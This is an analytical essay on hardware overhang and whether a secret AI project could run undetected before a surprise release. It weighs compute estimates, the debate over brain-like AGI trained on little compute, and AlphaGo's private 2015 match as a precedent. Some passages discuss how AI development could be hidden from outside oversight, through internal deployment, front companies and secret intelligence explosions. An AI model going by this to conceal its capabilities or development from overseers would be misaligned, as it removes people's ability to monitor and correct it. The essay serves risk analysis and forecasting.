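# Hardware overhang and secret AI projects: how long undisclosed development can run before a surprise release

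## The argument and its five premises

The computers needed for a much more capable artificial intelligence may already exist, with only engineering work left to do. If so, a well-funded group could be far into that work without the public knowing, and its result could appear suddenly. There was a small precedent in October 2015, when AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in private. The public heard nothing until 27 January 2016, when DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), announced the result in a blog post, *AlphaGo*.

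Forecasters of AI call the starting point a *hardware overhang*: enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software to run on it does. The rest concerns an *undisclosed project*, meaning AI development whose existence, or whose level of achievement, the public does not know about, and a *surprise release*, the first public showing of a system well beyond what informed outsiders expected at that date. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

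1. Sufficient hardware exists to build and run the more capable system.
2. What remains is engineering. Building, combining and scaling published methods would do it, with no new scientific idea (an *engineering-only advance*).
3. Some group has the money and the motive to try without telling anyone.
4. That group can stay unnoticed long enough to succeed.
5. It would then be far enough ahead to surprise informed outsiders.

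Some of these premises make others harder to believe. The more hardware the system needs under premise 1, the less plausible premise 4 becomes, because larger purchases are harder to make quietly. And if published methods suffice, the group's rivals know them too, which makes it harder to build a long *lead*, the number of months by which a hidden system is ahead of the best publicly known one.

### Training, running and compute

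A modern AI system is a *model*, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training a model means feeding it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. Running a model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Both take *compute*, or computing power. Engineers measure the total in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one addition or multiplication) and the speed in FLOP per second.

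The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026). One Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of AI hardware (an *H100-equivalent*), performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so it would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to do that much computation. A hundred thousand H100s would need twelve days at full speed, or about five weeks at a third of full speed. Developers therefore put tens of thousands of these chips into data centres, large buildings with their own power supply and cooling.

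Once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies of the finished model at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several developers had adopted inference-time scaling, which means letting a model compute for longer on each problem to get a better answer. A developer with spare chips can therefore also use them to make an already trained model more capable.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. The definition depends on the date because a secret system that would have surprised people one year may be ordinary the next.

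### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from the argument. The weak one is that a company is some months ahead of its own public products. The strong one is that an unknown group is close to building human-level AI, a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

For the weak conclusion, premises 1 and 2 hold automatically because the system already exists inside the company, and the company plainly has the money. The conclusion still needs a small part of premise 4, that the company can keep quiet about its newest model's abilities between finishing the model and selling it. It does not need premise 5, because a company can be ahead of its own products while level with its rivals.

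The strong conclusion requires demanding versions of all five premises. "Sufficient hardware" has to mean enough for human-level AI, and the group itself has to control it, because hardware it cannot buy or rent is no help. No necessary idea can still be missing. The group has to keep its existence, or at least its purpose, secret, possibly for years. Even then, the premises show only that some group *could* succeed. The conclusion that one nearly has also requires that a group actually started, and early enough.

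Five premises can each be likely and still be unlikely to all be true. A reader who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the figure is about 3 per cent. Evidence for the weak conclusion also gives little support to the strong one. If a famous company admits that it kept a model to itself for half a year, we learn almost nothing about groups nobody has heard of.

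### Three kinds of undisclosed project

When a known company has an unreleased system, outsiders know who its investors are and roughly what it is trying to build, but not how far it has got. The company may meanwhile use the system itself, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, calls *internal deployment*. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Outsiders do not see the faults that public use would expose, and most legal duties begin only at release, a gap that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes.

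**A private group that nobody watches** could be a start-up, a trading firm or a rich individual with a rented office. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the possibility of such a group seriously in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that far exceed human intelligence, partly because AI research at the time needed only a personal computer. He thought that projects with heavy physical equipment would be easier to monitor. Frontier training runs have since reached 10^26 FLOP, which requires much heavier equipment. The strong conclusion is mostly about private groups of this kind, which would also find it hardest to explain why they have the hardware.

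A government running a secret AI programme has money, secrecy laws and sites for its facilities. The standard comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Bostrom puts its peak workforce at about 130,000 people, most of them construction workers or building operators. Much of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a national AI effort in the United States would involve, deals with the security of buildings, staff, energy and the hardware supply chain. A programme can be secret from the public without being secret from rivals. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

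Mixed cases are likely. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that looked close to success. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to bring in the White House themselves, so that a president who already knows about the project will treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

### Two durations

The question "How long could this stay secret?" combines two lengths of time. The *build time* runs from the start of work to a working system, and the *holding period* runs from then until the public learns what the system can do. We can infer from the closed-door Go match that the holding period was at least three and a half months, but not how long DeepMind had worked beforehand.

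A known company has to keep only the holding period secret, since everyone assumes it is building something. An unwatched private group has to hide the build and then the holding period, and the build may well take longer. Kokotajlo guesses, without listing cases, that a frontier capability usually exists for roughly three to nine months before it is announced. This estimate covers only the holding period, so using it as the total time a secret project could run leaves out the build.

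The holding period also differs from the lead. Bostrom gives the example of British government cryptographers, who knew two central ideas of public-key cryptography (encryption between people who share no secret beforehand) from the early 1970s. Academics found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. By then the government had lost its lead, but its earlier discovery was still secret and was confirmed only later.

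### Who has made the argument

None of the argument's sources contains all of it. The hardware part is the oldest, and *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) reconstructs it from earlier writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In this reconstruction, cheap hardware will exceed the processing power of the human brain within several decades, and somebody will probably write the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. This reasoning doesn't involve a secret group, and twenty years is ample time for new scientific ideas. It therefore supports premise 1, but only a claim loosely related to premise 2.

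Bostrom added secrecy to the argument by asking whether governments would see a decisive AI project coming. He noted that capable researchers leave trails, such as papers, degrees and conference talks, and that an intelligence agency that only wanted to track the leading project could watch the few with the most funding. A project kept secret from the start would be harder to catch. It could use an ordinary software company as a front, and only a careful reading of the code would reveal the difference. Such a reading takes so much skilled labour that an agency could check only a few suspects. Bostrom concluded that a total intelligence failure "cannot be ruled out".

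Bostrom did not rely on premise 2, though. In the sudden leap he describes, somebody finds one key insight that everyone had missed. He thought a system with many parts to tune and fit together would probably take a larger project. An engineering-only advance looks a lot like tuning and fitting, so by his reasoning it should come from a larger project, which is easier to notice.

Bostrom's treatment of leads drew an objection that bears on premise 5. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on that chapter, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage,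 especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know the most, while everyone else judges by what they themselves know. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means roughly human-level AI.) In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years off. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later. If the eventual inventors could not tell that a breakthrough was near, an outsider's sense that none is near is weak evidence.

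Readers have taken Yudkowsky to be claiming that a secret laboratory might already have AGI. One commenter objected that this was technically possible, but that seeing no sign of such a laboratory is still weak evidence against it. Another replied that Yudkowsky was only explaining why no clear warning would come, and the text supports this reading. He wrote that people also say AGI is "fifty years" away when it really is, so their saying it is not evidence of a hidden project. He also thought it was hard to guess how many more insights AGI would need, so premise 2 does not have his support.

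*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* (2025) comes closest to the full argument. The essay is about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every domain. Its writer calls a secret explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible" and does not argue that any explosion will happen. In the essay's scenario, an existing AI company keeps the explosion secret. The writer's main guess is that the company would need perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion, within a range of $70 million to $2 trillion.

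The writer grants that AI companies have rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but expects this to change. Once a model is most valuable for doing the company's own research, selling it matters less. The company also gains reasons for secrecy, since foreign states might steal the model, rivals would race harder, and a government might step in. AI systems would do much of the work, so fewer people would have to keep the secret. Most of the data centres would be built before the intelligence explosion began, so there would be little new construction to reveal it. Kokotajlo goes further and expects the first AGI to be a closely guarded secret for some months by default. Both forecasts are based on companies' motives, and companies had so far behaved differently.

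One commenter on the 2025 essay doubted the sudden jump, and added that competition reduces the value of a small lead because a slightly worse model is often cheap and good enough. The writer replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and abrupt outside it. Suppose a company keeps releasing a model every six months while its internal progress doubles in speed. Each release then contains what used to be a year of progress, so outsiders see a jump that nobody inside the company experienced.

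## Hardware overhang: does enough computing power already exist?

Premise 1 claims both that enough hardware exists to *run* the more capable system and that enough exists to *build* it. Building includes the failed experiments as well as the final training run, and one claim could be true without the other. "Hardware overhang" first referred only to running a system. Forecasters then extended the term to building one, and later to what happens when a pause in AI development ends, so the definitions need to be clarified before anyone estimates how much hardware exists.

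### What people mean by an overhang

In their 2010 conference talk, Shulman and Sandberg also asked what follows if cheap hardware does *not* quickly lead to the software. According to Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), hardware keeps improving after it is good enough for a human-level mind. When somebody writes the program, the available machines are much better than it needs, and that surplus is the overhang.

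Sandberg had some evidence that software was limiting progress in AI. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that some research steps have to be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten. This evidence is dated because it predates most of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), where extra compute has brought large and fairly regular gains.

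Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter written with Anna Salamon, called much the same situation a "computing overhang". They argued that if the algorithms take a long time to find and computing gets cheaper in the meantime, the first AI's owners could copy it across existing machines until AIs outnumber people. They do not assume that chips will keep improving at their historical rate, or that hardware sets the pace of software.

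Bostrom used the term in a theory about how fast an AI's intelligence would grow. *Superintelligence 6*, the online reading group's session on that chapter, summarises his formula, in which growth in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). An overhang lowers recalcitrance because the owner of a human-level program can improve it just by giving it more machines. Bostrom's overhang therefore matters mostly after somebody has built human-level AI.

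*Hardware overhang*, an entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, also uses the general definition, in which hardware for many systems exists before the software does. The definition covers hardware that people could *divert* to the new systems, so the chips don't have to be sitting idle, which matters for an objection below.

The newest meaning of "overhang" comes from debates about pausing AI. Suppose a law stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips keep improving. When the law lapses, developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and capabilities might jump back towards their old trend. "Overhang" here means the gap between what AI can do after the pause and what it could have done without one. A ban alone can create this kind of overhang, even if no key idea is missing.

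Zach Stein-Perlman would prefer that people stop using the term "compute overhang", or at least define it each time. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* he reports asking friends what it meant and getting different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He considers this concept useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so a statement about hardware is informative only if it specifies the methods. He adds that forecasters should care about how much hardware a laboratory uses, and how much it could use if it wanted, rather than the global supply. If people keep using the term, he would define an overhang by how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

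One commenter replied that it is still useful to ask whether researchers are one or a few easy-to-find insights away from building AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs so far. The answer is bound to be imprecise, because even someone who knew every possible AGI design would not know how long people would take to find the right one.

Another comment distinguishes a "post-AGI" overhang, which is roughly Bostrom's, from a "pre-AGI" overhang, in which an algorithm sufficient for AGI is found before developers have scaled training as far as they could. According to the comment, a pre-AGI overhang could already exist in two ways. Current algorithms might be enough with some obvious additions and a scaling effort smaller than a Manhattan Project, or they might fall short while highly significant insights are within reach. Only the first fits the whole secret-project argument,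 because the second contradicts premise 2, that no new idea is missing.

### Which comes last, the program or the machines

Suppose that when someone first writes a working AI program, the world already has far more hardware than one copy needs. Because programs are easy to copy, one system could become thousands or millions in the time it takes to copy the files and free up the machines. The owner could also run fewer copies at higher speed, or a single larger version.

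If researchers work out the program first, they will have barely enough computing power to run it. Sandberg expected the first AI to take up all of the largest computer a project could get, a future counterpart of the Sequoia supercomputer or Google's servers. There would be little spare capacity for a second copy, so copies would stay rare and increase only as fast as factories produced hardware.

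Optimists about software should therefore expect human-level AI to arrive early and its power to grow fairly gradually afterwards, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late, with an abrupt jump in power. Sandberg found it hard to make a coherent case for it arriving both late and smoothly.

In modern AI, every large training run leaves the developer with a hardware overhang, because the chips that trained the model can then run many copies of it. This is true even if hardware was the scarce input throughout. With 100,000 H100s and one copy per chip, the developer has 100,000 copies on the day training ends.

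### How many brains' worth of chips

Measuring the overhang requires an estimate of how much compute a human-level mind needs. The usual estimate comes from philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts the nerve impulses that cross the brain's synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), between 10^13 and 10^15 every second. Imitating the effect of one crossing might take 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He gave a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

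An H100 also runs at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so on this estimate one chip does the arithmetic of one brain. Take 20 million as a round figure for the world's stock of frontier AI chips, and count each as one H100. Together they perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second, and dividing by 10^15 gives 20 million brain-equivalents. The unit matters here, because newer chips each do the work of more than one H100, so 20 million physical chips of mixed age would come to a larger number of H100-equivalents. An error of two or three times in the chip count is still small beside the uncertainty about the brain:

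| FLOP per second to match one brain | Brain-equivalents in 20 million H100s |
|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion |
| 10^15 | 20 million |
| 10^17 | 200,000 |
| 10^21 | 20 |

The first three rows describe an overhang by AI Impacts' definition, and the last does not. But the calculation covers only arithmetic speed, and without suitable software, 20 million H100s do not match even one brain.

Memory limits could drastically reduce the total. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. If a brain-like program had to store one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, it would fill the memory of 1,250 to 12,500 chips, and the 20 million chips would hold only 1,600 to 16,000 such programs. Nobody knows whether a program would need a byte per synapse. Copies of today's models can also share one stored set of numbers, which reduces the memory needed per copy, though copies that each kept learning separately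 could not share everything.

Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, is another limit. An H100 reads a little over 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so it reaches full speed only if it performs about 300 operations for every byte it fetches. A program that used each number only once after fetching it would leave more than 99 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

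The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to find and train the system. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP that developers already use to train a single model. Developers' methods may be inefficient. The comparison may also understate the compute required, since evolution did an enormous amount of searching to produce the brain, and a research group without the finished design would have to do some searching of its own.

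Stein-Perlman's point about laboratories also applies to the worldwide total of twenty million brain-equivalents. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a group with a thousand chips has only a thousand of these, and the rest are no help to it. A thousand might be plenty to run a system, but whether it is enough to build one depends on the method.

### A brain in a box in a basement

*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) makes the strongest current case that a small group could need very little compute to build AGI. Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks that large language models (LLMs), the models behind today's chatbots, will never reach AGI, whatever developers add to them. He expects AGI to come from a different learning algorithm, one much closer to what the human cortex does.

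Byrnes takes the brain as proof that there is an algorithm for intelligence, with a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units of broadly similar structure, and the instructions for growing the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. People with the same brain design as their ancestors on the savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Based on his views about what the brain computes, Byrnes guesses that human-level AI would need something like one consumer gaming chip to run at human speed, and that the same chip could train it from scratch.

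Byrnes puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for LLMs in 2022, when OpenAI was probably training GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed would finish in about 230 days and ten would finish in 23. He expects researchers to use at least ten or so and training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, which roughly agrees with his compute estimate. A small firm could afford ten H100s, and he considers them nearly impossible to track. He thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could use the method once it was known.

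Byrnes also guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from the point where the new algorithm first does anything impressive to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks it would take at most two years of calendar time, and that a single training run might be enough.

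Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a worse version of the algorithm would come first. It would waste compute and so first become useful on a very large cluster, and developers would probably combine it with LLMs. He expects somebody with much more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Greenblatt also doubted that a simple core implies a short project. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet getting LLMs to their present level took many years of research and development.

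Another reason to expect intermediate stages is that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many improvements that do some good on their own. But people copying the brain wouldn't have to follow evolution's order, and their copy, like a steam engine copied piece by piece, may not work until the last piece is in place.

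Byrnes replied to Greenblatt that few people will pay attention to partial versions of the new method until the work is nearly complete, because LLMs will already do everything those versions can do, and do it better. He compared LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo. Greenblatt responded that this comparison weakens the case for the basement scenario, since it suggests that LLMs will automate a good deal of human work first and that the new method will then need vast computing resources to beat the best people.

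Greenblatt has the better evidence on this point, because LLMs are a real case of a simple idea that needed years of work and a lot of hardware. Byrnes's compute figure is a guess that he explicitly doesn't defend in the essay. His case for a better algorithm is stronger than his case that it will need little compute from the start.

Even if Byrnes is right, his argument supports premise 1 but undermines premise 2. His group needs almost no hardware because it has discovered something new, so engineering with published methods would not be enough. He also doesn't describe a particularly secretive group. He thinks progress toward AGI is limited mainly by the work of researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. In his scenario, the surprise could come mostly from people ignoring published work.

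*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks dating from the 1950s, modern deep learning from around 2010, and the transformer, the design behind LLMs, from 2017. It argues that even a new method for reaching AGI would very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and would probably use deep learning too. If so, today's chips would suit the new method reasonably well, and the companies that own most of them would also have much of the necessary expertise. That would shorten the time a basement group had the method to itself.

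### Hardware that is already busy

The main objection to a large overhang is that AI developers use hardware about as fast as they can get it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues against Bostrom that any AI that showed promise would already be running near the limit of the hardware its developers could plausibly obtain, so they could not suddenly give it much more. Expecting otherwise assumes that researchers would "leave money on the table". A participant in *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued that if hardware is cheap and can partly make up for poor software, it would be surprising if a project reached human level without having bought a lot of it.

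Others in that discussion looked for exceptions. One suggestion was that weaker systems might not benefit from the extra machines at all, until the right algorithm suddenly can. That may be true, but the overhang doesn't explain the sudden change in the algorithm. Another was that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that its makers never had. That would make a difference to a small team, but hardly to a government project that could buy what it wanted.

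The objection is mostly right for today's methods, but chips already in use can be reassigned. If the 20 million H100s all worked on one training run at a third of full speed for 100 days, they would perform nearly 6 × 10^28 FLOP, almost 600 times a run of 10^26. It is therefore physically possible to scale up the largest training run a great deal, which is an overhang on Stein-Perlman's preferred definition. But the chips are spread across many data centres, whose competing owners have their own customers and models, and no single developer could quickly take over more than a fraction. A private group would have to outbid those owners or find hardware they didn't want.

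An overhang relative to a better, undiscovered method can be large even when every chip is busy, because most of the chips would be used inefficiently. If Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP were correct, a cluster that now spends five weeks on one run of 10^26 FLOP could train 5,000 of his systems in the same time. The cluster's owner would only have to change the program. A fully booked supply of chips is therefore weak evidence of how abrupt a software breakthrough would be.

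### Looking for overhangs elsewhere

Other technologies also depend on one crucial input, as AI depends on chips, so their history might show how common overhangs are. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly once the obstacle was gone. The search drew on 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, several hundred graphs in all, and found no good example.

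The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. Record-setting stopped in 1939, resumed briefly in 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. The war had produced the jet engine, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid gains followed, but they stopped before the record caught up with the old trend. AI Impacts notes that few people spent much on fast cars, and that somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds the United States navy between the world wars as a slightly similar case, though the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

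These searches test for overhang after a pause, which is a different kind of delay from a missing idea. Fibre-optic cables are closer to the missing-idea case. Their capacity grew in generations, most of which needed one significant design change. The fourth generation needed three changes to work together, so it came late, and capacity then rose fast enough to catch up with the old trend. AI Impacts set the case aside because the delay came from inside the technology, but the software-last story predicts that kind of delay. One reader of AI Impacts also objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

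Economists call inventions that people could have made much earlier "ideas behind their time", and they seem to be rare. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes how the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come sooner. Most could not have. The aeroplane, for instance, had to wait for an engine with enough power for its weight.

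Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies seldom depend on a breakthrough that anyone could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Few people were trying to improve suitcases, while AI companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better algorithms, so easy insights should be scarcer in AI. Byrnes replies that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, yet the proof may turn out to be simple. He also points to the cortex as evidence that a better learning algorithm is possible. That evidence doesn't show when somebody will find one, and his own guess is 5 to 25 years.

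## Engineering without a new idea, and the case of AlphaGo

A group that wanted to use Byrnes's algorithm would first have to discover it. Premise 2 is about projects that can skip that step because the ideas they need are already published. An advance counts as engineering-only if a strong team with enough money and hardware, and every paper available on the day it started, could have reached the result without first discovering something the papers lacked.

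Outsiders get less warning of an engineering advance than of a scientific one. A new idea usually appears in a paper before anyone builds a working system from it, so people who follow the field can see the system coming. If the ideas are already public, the finished system can appear without any further paper. Readers can work out from the existing papers that the system may be possible, but not when somebody will build it or whether anybody is trying.

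### The reactor and the aeroplane

Enrico Fermi and Wilbur Wright, Yudkowsky's examples of inventors who misjudged their own prospects, fit this definition only in part.

When Fermi doubted the chain reaction in early 1939, physicists had only just learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Nobody had measured how many new neutrons each split releases, and with too few of them the reaction dies out. His doubt was about an unknown fact of nature, which engineering could not supply. Teams in Paris and New York measured the number that spring and found it high enough to make a reactor conceivable. Most of the remaining work was engineering. Fermi's team had to obtain very pure graphite and uranium and build a large enough stack of both, which it started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

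American physicists also left a trace when they stopped publishing on fission in 1940. Two years later, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the absence of papers and wrote to Stalin about it. An engineering-only project is less likely to be detected this way, because outsiders don't expect it to publish.

The Wrights fit the definition less well. Published tables of wing lift had misled them, so in late 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 wing shapes. They had also worked out for themselves how to balance an aircraft by twisting its wings. On a strict reading, these were new ideas. They count as engineering only if the definition allows a team to solve research problems as they arise, and then almost any invention would qualify.

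The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, but much of the world did not believe it until Wilbur flew in front of crowds in France in August 1908. In 1904 and 1905 they were flying over a pasture near Dayton, Ohio, next to a tram line. The two bicycle makers were years ahead of everyone else with little concealment, mostly because outsiders did not take the reports seriously. This is a precedent for a small group with a long lead, but the Wrights' machine was cheap, and a project that needs thousands of AI chips would be much harder to overlook.

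AlphaGo makes a better test, because DeepMind published both the design and the dates.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Checking every possible game would mean following about 250^150, or 10^360, sequences of moves in Go, compared with about 10^123 in chess. A program therefore has to consider only a few promising moves in each position and estimate who is winning without playing to the end.

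For the first job, DeepMind trained a *policy network*, a neural network that takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. It learned to predict human players' moves from 30 million positions in games on KGS, an online Go server. On positions outside the training data, it predicted the move correctly 57 per cent of the time.

DeepMind then improved the policy network through self-play. A copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 games for every move.

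A second kind of network, the *value network*, estimates which side will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised the results. Successive positions in one game differ by a single stone but share the same winner, so the network could do well in training by recognising the game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and trained the network on those. This time the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

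During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many continuations of the game and keeps statistics on them. In each simulation, the program repeatedly picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through this move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus *u* makes the program try plausible moves early, and it shrinks as N grows. When a simulation reaches a position the search has not explored, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives one estimate, *v*, and a much faster and cruder move-picker plays the game out to the end to give another, *z*. The program averages the two and uses the average to update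 Q for every move along the path. When its time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

To the team's surprise, the original policy network, which imitated people, worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

### What was already in print

Most of these parts were old by 2015. Researchers had introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and the strongest Go programs already combined it with simpler move predictors. The method for learning from self-play dates from 1992. Programs had used neural networks to evaluate Go positions in the 1990s, but they played weakly.

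Two papers in December 2014 brought the recipe much closer to completion. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) described a network they had trained at the University of Edinburgh, which predicted 44.4 per cent of expert moves. They wrote that adding layers and filters (the pattern detectors within each layer) had almost always improved accuracy, that running time was their main constraint, and that they had not reached the limits of scaling. They also suggested that pattern recognition might be what computers still needed to close the gap with people.

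Google's own researchers had already gone further. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 55 per cent with a larger network of 12 layers. Their smallest network, with three layers, won 3.4 per cent of its games against the older program GnuGo, while the 12-layer one won 97.2 per cent. They also connected the network to a tree search. Because the network was far slower than the search, they let the search continue while a graphics chip processed a batch of positions, and AlphaGo used the same approach. They openly gave their overall goal in the paper as a strong Go program, and all four later co-authored the *Nature* paper.

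Anyone who read these papers could see that a bigger network played better, that it could be combined with search, and that a well-funded company was working on it. The main thing missing was a good way to judge positions. Clark and Storkey had named the difficulty of judging positions as one of the two main reasons Go was hard for computers.

The value network filled that gap, and whether AlphaGo was an engineering-only advance depends on how we classify that network. Silver and colleagues call their design a new approach and claim the first effective position evaluation for Go. The network contributed a great deal, since the complete program won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions that evaluated positions with only the value network or only played-out games. But a network trained by self-play had reached superhuman strength at backgammon decades earlier, so finding out that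 a value network would work in Go was harder than thinking of one. DeepMind used a deeper network, trained it on far better games, and found a way to stop it memorising them. That seems closer to engineering than to a new scientific idea, though a strict judge could disagree.

### From the 2014 papers to the Master games

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2014 | *Wired* reports Rémi Coulom's guess that a win over top players is about ten years off |
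| December 2014 | Google and Edinburgh researchers publish their move-prediction papers |
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 in private |
| 11 November 2015 | *Nature* receives DeepMind's paper |
| November 2015 | Hassabis hints at a surprise |
| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces the result |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul |
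| 18 May 2016 | Google reveals the chips that AlphaGo used in Seoul |
| 29 December 2016 – 4 January 2017 | An anonymous player called "Master" beats leading professionals online |

The project's exact start date is unclear. According to a University of Alberta course timeline, David Silver, who led the work, joined DeepMind full-time in 2013 after working for it as a consultant. He had earlier helped build MoGo, the first strong program to use Monte Carlo search. The project was certainly under way by December 2014, so the build took at least ten months.

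DeepMind needed outsiders for the private match and bound at least one of them to secrecy. A colleague rang Toby Manning of the British Go Association to ask if he was free in the week of 5 October, but would not say why. According to Manning, in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, DeepMind explained the purpose only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. He refereed five formal games in the mornings. In the afternoons the two sides played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan won two of those. Manning also reports that Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the first four formal games from the game records, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan. She doubted that it was strong enough to play the world's top professionals, but in March it beat one of them.

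The people who knew the result included the paper's 20 authors, Fan, Manning, and the journal's editors and reviewers. As far as the public record shows, nobody leaked it. Hassabis came closest to doing so in November, when an interviewer for the Royal Society asked whether he might have a surprise about Go. He smiled and said he couldn't talk about it yet, but that "in a few months I think there will be quite a big surprise". The American Go Association passed this on to its readers as a hint that his team had cracked the game, so attentive Go players had a good clue about two months before the announcement.

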